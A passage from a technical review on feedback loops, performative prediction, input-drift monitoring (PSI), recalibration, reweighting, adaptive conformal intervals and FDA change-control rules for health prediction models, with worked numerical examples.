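Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this loop self-negating, because the response prevents the predicted outcome. In a self-fulfilling loop, the response helps cause the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example of a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but patients need at least a 10% chance for doctors to put them on a machine that oxygenates the blood, so the patient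 doesn't get the machine and dies. Retraining on many such cases would further lower the predicted survival of similar patients.

Self-fulfilling loops are harder to notice than self-negating ones because the deaths that a prediction helps cause are counted as correct predictions. A self-negating loop makes a good model look bad, which at least prompts someone to investigate.

### Performative prediction

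Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem a general mathematical form. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In performative prediction, the data come from D(θ), the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on the model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

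PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data changes nothing. If θ_S is stable, it minimises

E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

The difference is that the distribution stays fixed in the second formula while θ varies.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for districts. Suppose half the districts have a 70% risk of an outbreak and half have a 30% risk. Agencies move aid from the second group to the first. For every 10 points by which a prediction is above 50%, the true risk falls by 2 points, and for every 10 points below 50%, it rises by 2. The results for the high-risk districts, with the average squared error across all districts, are:

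| Model | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 66.0% | 0.2260 |
| Retrained once | 66.0% | 66.8% | 0.2218 |
| Stable | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2222 |
| Optimal | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2214 |

The stable model's predictions match what happens, but the optimal model has a slightly lower prediction error, which is the only sense in which it is optimal. It understates the risk in the high-risk districts, so less aid moves to them. The two groups of districts then stay further apart, which makes outbreaks easier to predict. An agency trying to protect the worst-off districts would not want that.

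In this example, each retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to a fifth of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, so that each retraining has a single best solution. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, at most 1/32 of the original distance, or about 3%, remains after five rounds.

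The condition can fail when people act on a threshold. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is always 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and always 1 otherwise. An agency could create this situation by sending fully effective aid whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%. The model predicts an outbreak, aid prevents it, and retraining lowers the prediction to zero. The next season no aid arrives, the outbreak happens, and retraining raises the prediction to one. This cycle repeats indefinitely because no stable model exists.

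This is a practical concern because health programmes often use thresholds. The problem is smaller when few patients have risks near the threshold, because a small change in the model then changes few patients' treatment.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. The stable and optimal models must be close together when people respond only weakly to predictions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to a stable model with the highest performative risk of any model available. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that there can also be several stable models when the theorem's conditions don't hold, so the result may depend on where retraining started.

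In unstable health settings, the most doubtful assumption is that D(θ) stays fixed, meaning that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever it is used. A new variant or a cut in aid breaks this assumption, and the stable model changes while developers are still retraining towards the old one. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results in a simulation of loan applicants that had no such outside changes.

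### Simulations of retraining in hospitals

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known estimates of the damage in health care. Vaid and colleagues used real records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, but simulated what happened after doctors received predictions. They varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They compared models at thresholds set to give 90% sensitivity.

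| Simulated situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a model of death once after its use | It loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Developers build a model of death after a model of kidney injury is in use | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

In the second situation, the model that predicts death becomes less accurate even though nobody has used it before. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so patients with the same early signs now survive more often. A hospital that kept careful records of one model's effects could still be surprised by the effects of another.

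If specificity fell by 20 percentage points, staff would get 200 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients who survive. The ranges are wide because the results depend so much on how doctors respond, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every situation.

Even without retraining, a useful model can appear to deteriorate when its predictions lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcomes. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated models whose true performance never changed. When predictions raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the share of correct alerts by about 65%, relative to their true values. A hospital might mistake such errors for a real decline and abandon a model that was helping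 to prevent many bad outcomes.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), another simulation study, advises comparing the old and new models on data from the same period before attributing a drop in performance to the new model. This removes the effect of differences between the two periods, but the wrong model can still score better on recorded outcomes. In the cholera example, a model that predicts 30% fits the records of the aided districts better than one that predicts 60%, but it is worse for deciding where to send aid.

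Retraining can also help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, regular retraining raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.893 over six years of past emergency department records. Nobody had acted on those predictions, so the model had not influenced the outcomes. None of these studies measured how much damage retraining does in a hospital where staff are using the model, so the figures from Vaid's simulations are not estimates of that damage.

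### Recovering the risk without intervention

A programme can start by recording what each model predicted, who received the prediction and what they did about it. *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, from Vaid's team at Mount Sinai, recommends such tracking. Tracking takes staff time, and some responses are hard to record, such as a nurse checking a patient more often. Records of aid don't show what would have happened without it. If every flagged district received aid, no similar districts without aid are left for comparison.

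Adding treatment to the model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so a model can associate treatment with higher risk and raise the predicted risk of people whom treatment has made safer. The adjustment works only if the records include everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how the model would have performed if nobody had acted on it. Their formula for the share of correct alerts is

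corrected share = observed share − (effect of the model on the overall outcome rate) / (share of people flagged)

Suppose the 100 flagged districts are among 500 in the country, and no district received aid before the model was in use. Aid prevented 30 outbreaks, so the model changed the national outbreak rate by −30/500 = −0.06. The corrected share is 0.30 + 0.06/0.20 = 0.60, which is the original hit rate.

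The correction depends on knowing how well the aid worked. Officials would calculate a hit rate of 40% if they believed that aid prevents a quarter of outbreaks, but 90% if they believed that it prevents two-thirds. The estimate of the aid's effect has to come from a trial or a careful comparison, and it can become outdated if the disease changes. Ansari and colleagues' method closely recovered the true performance in simulations, but the simulations met the conditions it requires. The method also assumes that predictions affect care only through alerts, which is not true if doctors can see every patient's score.

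Randomly withholding some predictions is a more direct way to measure a model's accuracy. Staff treat those patients or districts as they would have without the model, and the outcomes show how accurate the predictions were. However, this harms people who would have benefited from a response to the prediction. If agencies withheld aid from 10 of the 100 flagged districts, about three preventable outbreaks would happen, and the estimated hit rate would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Withholding aid from 50 would reduce the margin to about 14 points but allow 15 preventable outbreaks.

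Withholding the prediction is less drastic than withholding aid, because local staff can still send help for other reasons. But Ansari and colleagues warn that even this becomes hard to justify once the model is part of standard care. Withholding aid is easiest to justify ethically when supplies are short. If there is enough aid for only 50 of 100 districts at equal risk, a lottery prevents as many outbreaks as any other method of allocation, and the districts that receive no aid serve as the comparison group.

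*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to estimate a treatment's effect without withholding it at random. If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% should be nearly alike except for the treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates its effect. The method needs many patients near the threshold, so 100 districts would be too few, and the result may not apply to people at much higher risk. Updating the threshold complicates the comparison, because a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%, and earlier patients' outcomes may have caused that rise.

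Another approach is to model how predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes models that take their own prediction as an input, so that they can estimate what would happen after each prediction they could announce. This greatly improved accuracy in the paper's experiments. But with a different rule for choosing which prediction to announce, the same model could steer people towards a chosen outcome. Even a rule that only maximises accuracy is dangerous in intensive care, because if doctors withdraw treatment from patients who are predicted to die, predicting death may be the surest way to be right.

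## Tests of monitoring, recalibration and retraining

Randomly withholding predictions is a good way to measure a model's accuracy, but few health programmes will do it. Most monitoring starts instead with the model's inputs, which arrive every day. If they change, staff can look for the cause and decide whether the model needs correcting.

### Comparing old and new inputs

Guan and colleagues describe input monitoring as comparing a reference sample, usually the training data, with a sample from a recent window, such as the past month. A formula measures how much the two differ, and staff investigate if the difference passes a limit they chose in advance. They can monitor the model's predictions the same way, for example to notice that the share of patients flagged has doubled.

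The population stability index (PSI) is a widely used measure that comes from credit scoring. It divides an input into bins and compares the share of people in each bin. Write p for a bin's share in the training data and q for its share now:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

No term can be negative, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. Suppose the patients at a clinic have become older:

| Age | Training data | Now | Contribution to PSI |
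|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| 25–49 | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 50 and over | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.248 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the usual convention, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) sets the upper limit at 0.2. The clinic's change is therefore small by the first convention and significant by the second. Neither limit indicates how much accuracy the model has lost.

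Fixed limits are also not adjusted for the number of records and bins. If nothing has changed and the training sample is very large, the average PSI is roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of new records. A clinic with ten bins and 100 new patients a month would have an average PSI of 0.09, and its monthly PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) turns the index into a statistical test, which controls the rate of such false alarms. But with 10,000 new patients and ten bins, even a PSI of 0.002 would be statistically significant. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* warns that standard methods pick up clinically meaningless differences when there are this many records. A health service should therefore check both whether a change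 is larger than chance would produce and whether it is large enough to matter.

A nearly empty bin can also dominate the PSI. If a diagnostic code goes from 0.01% of records to 5%, that bin alone contributes 0.31. If the code never appeared in the training data, the PSI is infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure, has an upper limit, so it avoids this problem, but it is less sensitive to real changes.

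The PSI examines one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose most patients over 50 used to be women and now most are men, but the overall shares of women and of people over 50 are the same. The PSI is zero for both sex and age. Researchers can detect such changes by training a second model to tell old records from new ones. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* used this method on records from an emergency department in Western Australia. The model distinguished records from 2016–17 from those of the following six years with an AUROC of 0.701.

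Missing and late data need their own checks, since they tracked the loss of calibration better than demographic change did in the four hospital systems in Kopanitsa's study. Staff can count the share of records that lack each input and measure how long results take to arrive. Suppose a clinic creates 400 records a week and 10% usually lack a blood test. Chance alone will hardly ever push that share above 14.5%, so a higher figure is a good reason to call the laboratory. A sudden fall in the share also matters, because a model may have learned to treat a missing value as a warning sign, as the Nigerian HIV model apparently did.

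### Whether changes in inputs track performance

Monitoring inputs is most useful if the changes it detects coincide with changes in performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (2025), using MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 to predict death in hospital from patients' characteristics and their diagnosis and procedure codes.

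In one study, researchers first measured how different the inputs were in each pair of years and sorted the years into two groups with similar data. Then they trained a model on each year, tested it on every year, and grouped the years again by model performance. The two groupings nearly matched. For the sensitivity of the random forest models, the data split after 2014 and performance split after 2013, so the groupings agreed on 11 of 12 years. Of the 24 statistical tests in the main results, 23 gave a p-value below 0.05.

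These p-values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. If the data and the models' performance each changed once, at unrelated, random times, the two changes would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time, compared with the reported p-value of 0.02.

Both splits fall around the hospital's switch to a new edition of the diagnostic codes, so the study mostly shows that one large coding change altered the inputs and worsened the models' performance, even after the researchers merged old and new codes into common categories. A hospital would know the date of such a change anyway. The dates in the database are accurate only to within a year, though Fernández-Narro and colleagues reached the same conclusions with the original three-year periods. They analysed all the years together, so they did not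 test whether an alarm would have sounded before performance fell.

The Australian emergency department is a harder test because its data changed in more ordinary ways. Researchers trained a model on 2016–17 data to predict which patients would be admitted. The PSI for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the next 24 quarters. On average, the model ranked patients at least as well as in training, but its expected calibration error rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Its forecasts of beds needed were off by an average of 7.4 a day.

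An alarm based on that index would have correctly signalled a problem, but it would have sounded almost continuously for six years. It therefore would not have singled out early 2022, when performance fell most sharply during the state's first major COVID-19 wave.

### False alarms and late outcomes

A hospital that tests 50 inputs every week at the 5% significance level can expect two or three false alarms a week. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests reduces this to about one every 20 weeks, but makes real changes harder to detect.

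Some real changes in the data do not harm a model's predictions. If a clinic starts opening on Saturdays, more people of working age may come. The PSI for age will rise, but the model doesn't need correcting if it already predicts well for them. Staff can reduce unnecessary alarms by mainly monitoring the inputs the model relies on most. This would not have prevented the alarm in Australia, because the input that triggered it, the patient's main complaint, was the model's third most important.

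Missing a real shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Input monitoring can't detect a pure concept shift, so staff also have to compare predictions with outcomes. *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift* describes this method as ideal but impractical, because outcomes can take years to arrive and may require tests that patients would not otherwise have. The comparison also takes a great deal of staff time and money.

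Small numbers cause a further delay. If a model predicts five deaths a month in a district but the true rate has risen to seven, the difference would typically take about five months to stand out from chance. A programme ten times larger could detect the change in the first month. If the model predicts the outcome of a six-month course of tuberculosis treatment, both would have to wait another six months.

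### Corrections and the data they need

Staff who find a problem can choose between several corrections:

| Correction | Data needed | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recent predictions, plus outcomes if the aim is a set sensitivity | Who gets flagged |
| New intercept | Recent predictions and outcomes | Raises or lowers everyone's risk |
| New intercept and slope | The same, with enough outcomes at both high and low predicted risks | Also spreads risks out or pulls them together |
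| Reweighting for case mix | Recent inputs and the original training records | Makes the model fit the people it now meets |
| Full retraining | Enough recent inputs and outcomes to build a model | Everything, including the ranking |

Changing the threshold can be the easiest correction because a clinic doesn't need outcome data to flag the 10% of visits with the highest scores, as in the South African HIV study.

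Changing the intercept adds one number, a, to every prediction on the logit scale:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

Suppose a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 1,000 recent patients, and 150 of them have the outcome. Their odds are 1.59 times what the model predicted, so the correction is a = ln(1.59) = 0.46. Under pure label shift, the prior-odds formula gives the same correction. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the odds multiplier is about 1.3 to 1.9. With 100 patients and 15 outcomes, it is 0.9 to 2.7, so the clinic couldn't be sure that the risk had risen.

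If predictions are also too extreme or not extreme enough, staff can estimate a slope, b, and multiply the old logit by b before adding a.

Neither correction changes the ranking, as long as b is positive. Both work best with outcomes from the place where people will use the model. In *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show what happens without local outcomes. They trained a model to predict death among patients with sepsis and heart muscle injury, using 1,226 patients from MIMIC-IV, and tested it on 962 patients from an older database at the same Boston hospital and on 280 patients in Nanjing, China.

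They estimated a and b from held-out predictions in the training data and used the same values at both test sites. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row shows the score from predicting the site's average risk for every patient, calculated from the death rates.

| | Older Boston data | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Brier score, original model | 0.162 | 0.233 |
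| Brier score, recalibrated | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| Brier score, trained without extra weight on deaths | 0.148 | 0.191 |
| Brier score, average risk for everyone | 0.207 | 0.182 |

Recalibration improved both scores, but much of the error it corrected came from the extra weight the researchers had given deaths in training. This weighting inflates predicted risks, as it did in the South African HIV models. Training without it worked about as well as recalibration.

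In Nanjing, the recalibrated predictions still had a worse Brier score than assigning every patient the average risk. Their calibration intercept was −1.11, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 25%. The death rate was 34.5% in the training data but lower in Nanjing, and no adjustment based on the training data alone could reveal that difference. The model ranked patients there moderately well (AUROC 0.758), so estimating the intercept from local data would probably have helped a lot. Wang and colleagues say that local updating may be necessary.

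### Reweighting and aligning the data

When developers have many old records and few recent ones, a model trained on all of them may fit a population that no longer exists, while one trained only on the recent records may overfit. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tested a compromise that uses all the records but gives less weight to old ones that don't resemble the recent ones.

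They train a second model to estimate the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to the recent group. With s old records and n recent ones, the weight of an old record is

w = [P(recent | x) / P(old | x)] × (s / n), or 1 if that is smaller

This is the importance weight q(x)/p(x), capped at 1. Recent records always have a weight of 1. In the earlier tuberculosis example, young patients would keep their weight of 0.5, but the weight of old patients would fall from 3 to 1. The cap stops the method from counting one patient as several, which would make the model's estimates look more precise than they are.

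Elayan and colleagues used records of 166,394 heart attack patients in Sweden, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. They created artificial shifts by assigning patients to the "old" and "recent" groups by age.

When the age ranges overlapped and there were only 20,000 recent patients, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the closest to 1 of any method. When there were enough recent patients to build a model, training on their records alone gave a slightly better slope (0.95, compared with 0.92). When the age ranges didn't overlap, the old records got weights near zero, so the weighted model matched the one trained on recent patients alone, with a slope of 0.77 for 20,000 recent patients and 0.94 for the larger group.

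Elayan and colleagues' method improved calibration, but in the overlapping scenarios the ordinary model trained on all the data ranked patients best. They recommend always using their method because they expect no penalty, but their own result shows a small one when there are enough recent patients. They tested the models by resampling the same registry and did not use later patients. A ministry that bought its model from a company may not be able to use the method, because it requires the original training records.

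In the sepsis study, Wang and colleagues tried the reverse, changing the new patients' data to resemble the training data. They used the bins from the training data to transform the inputs that differed most. The PSI had shown substantial differences in Nanjing, especially in breathing rate, blood clotting time and a score for organ failure.

The PSI fell for most inputs, as intended, but AUROC also fell, by 0.003 to 0.023. The Brier score improved by up to 0.035. A plausible explanation is that some of the differences in the data reflected real differences between patients. Patients in Nanjing had a median breathing rate of 17 a minute, compared with 13 in the training data. If they were breathing faster because they were sicker, making their data resemble the training data removed useful information. It may also have lowered their predicted risks, which had been too high, and so improved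 the Brier score. A lower PSI is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked.

### When to retrain

Full retraining can repair the ranking, but it needs far more data. Elayan and colleagues calculated that their seven-input model required at least 33,123 patients. Cardiac arrest was so rare that a sample of this size would include about 70 cardiac arrests, or ten per input.

In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether a model needs retraining. They train a neural network called an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the original patients' data. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data less accurately, so the size of the error measures how unusual a new patient is. Developers can train it once and use it to assess patient data from other hospitals without sharing the original records.

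Staff then test the prediction model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. If it does badly only on unfamiliar patients, they may need to retrain it on data from such patients or stop using it for them. Poor performance on familiar patients suggests overfitting or concept shift. In Dutch data on deaths after heart valve replacement, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the model sometimes did poorly on one group despite an acceptable overall score. In other cases the overall score was poor, but the model did as well as expected on some groups.

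More frequent retraining may add little. In the Australian study, retraining every six months reduced the average daily bed error from 7.4 to 4.0, and retraining every three months reduced it to 4.5. The difference between the two schedules could be due to chance.

The bed error grew over the six years even with retraining. Each new version learned from all the records since 2016, so the latest records made up a small part of its training data. A shorter training window might have helped, but the researchers did not test one. Retraining can also make a model worse, either because people acted on its earlier predictions or because, as Guan and colleagues warn, it loses what it learned about rare conditions.

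### Forecast intervals that respond to errors

Forecasters learn the outcome within weeks, so they can correct their prediction intervals continually. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set the width of an interval. If 90% of past forecasts were within 200 cases of the true count, the 90% interval is the new forecast plus or minus 200. This works when new errors resemble old ones, but they don't in a surge.

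Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a simple rule for changing the width. Write α for the share of misses the forecaster is willing to accept, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The method replaces it with a working value α_t, which changes after every forecast:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. A miss lowers α_t, so the next interval is wider, and a hit raises it slightly, so the next one is narrower. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.0955, and nine hits bring it back to 0.1.

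The method has a guarantee that holds however the data change. After T forecasts, the actual share of misses differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof is short. If α_t falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome can't be a miss and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. So α_t can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, and the misses can't stay above or below their target for long enough to change the long-run average.

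For weekly forecasts, the long-run guarantee can take decades to become useful. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit is 181/T, so guaranteeing a share of misses within 5 percentage points of the target takes 3,620 weeks, or about 70 years. With γ = 0.1 it takes 200 weeks, but the intervals become erratic. One miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.01. If the next outcome is also a miss, α_t falls to −0.08, and the interval is infinitely wide for the next eight weeks, so a hospital can't use it to plan staffing.

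Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage. Five misses in a year of weekly forecasts give a coverage of about 90%, and all five could come in the five weeks when a new variant is spreading. A forecaster could also reach 90% by giving an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. The adjustment also comes late, because a miss in a forecast made four weeks ahead can't be detected until those four weeks have passed. Intervals issued in the meantime may be too narrow.

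Later research reduces some of these problems. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to the size of the shift and gives limits on coverage over shorter periods, provided that coverage changes smoothly with α_t. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents a method that also revises the past errors used to set the interval width. Its intervals adapt faster, but it still guarantees coverage only over the long run. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much this guarantee adds to a forecaster's total error.

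The practical results are encouraging but limited. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on daily stock market volatility, where it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis. They measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so several weeks of poor coverage could go unnoticed.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) extended a method that widens prediction intervals after misses and applied it to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's predictions of deaths in California four weeks ahead. The extended method corrected the hub's consistent underprediction in the winter of 2020–21. The correction did not come only from widening the intervals, because the method also used a second model trained on forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. The test also used past data and covered only one state.

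*TREA-Net* (2026) used a related method for dengue forecasts in Malaysia and Mexico. In four example forecasts made eight weeks ahead, the 90% intervals contained nearly all the outcomes. This is better than covering too few, but the intervals may be wider than necessary.

### Telling a model about a policy change

A method that learns from its errors can adjust only after it has made some. But health officials often know in advance that a policy will change, and they could give a model the date. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, using a version of the pretrained model TabPFN and Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021.

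The data were split into episodes of 30 time steps, each containing a known policy change. For each episode, the model received the other episodes as examples, along with the data up to the forecast date, and predicted the next three values. One version had no information about timing, while two others had an extra input that encoded how far each time step was from the policy change. None of the versions needed retraining.

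Knowing the date of the change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it and extending past it. The advantage shrank as data from the new period arrived.

All the versions, including the one without the date, had an input for whether the policy was expected to push cases up or down. The experiment therefore measures how much the date helps when the model already has the expected direction. Officials are often unsure of the direction, and some policies have little effect because nobody enforces them. If a policy meant to reduce cases has little effect, a model that predicts a drop on the announced date would predict too few cases. The experiment used past policy changes, so a live test would be valuable.

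Information about a change may still be useful when it arrives late. In artificial data, the errors of models without the date of the change rose almost tenfold when it happened. When Dudley and colleagues gave a model this information one step later, it immediately did as well as a model that had it from the start, while models without the date needed several more observations. A health ministry that forgot to announce the closure of its test sites could still improve the next forecast by recording the date.

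### Repeated local validation

Corrections depend on someone checking the model where it is used. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that these checks should replace one-off external validation as the standard test. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, even if they don't represent the places that will use the model. Many models also depend on how a hospital works. They write that if a model of hospital readmission did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that result would need explaining.

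Under one proposal, each site would test a model on its own past records, then run it silently, recording predictions without showing them to staff. The site would use the results to adjust the model, and would repeat the validation regularly after staff begin using it. A site without past records could start with the silent period. Because staff can't act on hidden predictions, the silent period also keeps the predictions from affecting the outcomes used to test them, but later rounds of validation don't.

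The main objection to local testing is that poor health systems lack the data and staff for it. Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable. Small samples can reveal gross errors, but they are less useful for measuring risk. Estimating the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes to within about 20% takes roughly 100 outcomes. If 2% of patients have the outcome, a clinic has to follow up about 5,000 people. A clinic with 100 new patients a month would need just over four years to enroll that many, and by then the model or the disease may have changed.

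Fifty such clinics could together collect the same data in a month. A shared test could miss a failure at one clinic, but it would detect a district-wide problem. The ministry could also have a small team trace a random sample of patients, so clinic staff don't have to follow everyone. Both options cost money that a programme facing aid cuts may not have.

External validation should therefore continue. A programme that can't yet run its own test needs evidence from elsewhere to decide which model to try, and results from several similar countries are much better than the developer's own figures. Programmes that can afford local validation should do that as well.

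### What American regulation covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. Its list of such products had 1,016 entries by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. A company that changes a device significantly may have to apply for permission again, which discourages frequent retraining.

The FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. The FDA published draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024 (King & Spalding,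 *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025).

The plans are optional. Companies still have the usual duties of device makers, such as reporting serious malfunctions, but this guidance doesn't require them to monitor the accuracy of a model they don't intend to change.

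Most of the public health models discussed so far fall outside the guidance. Forecasts of influenza admissions, PROVIDENT's list of high-risk neighbourhoods and estimates of malnutrition in Somalia don't diagnose or treat individual patients, so they are not medical devices. Some software that only advises clinicians is also exempt. The FDA has no authority over how clinics in Nigeria or South Africa use a model of HIV treatment.

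Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a medical device, and updates that American regulators approved with American patients in mind can affect programmes in other countries. A programme should therefore ask the company to announce updates and should check its threshold before installing one.

A ministry can also write its own rules for models that no regulator covers. *AEGIS* describes a system that decides what to do with an updated model using limits set in advance. In its test on sepsis data, the rules were to reject a model if its sensitivity was below 65%, send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity was below 66% or its specificity below 60%, and raise an alarm if the inputs had changed by a large enough amount. The one-point gap between rejection and review is probably too narrow, because with 300 sepsis cases the margin of error for sensitivity would be about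 5 points either way. A ministry with fewer cases would need a wider gap. It would also have to name someone with the authority to switch the model off.
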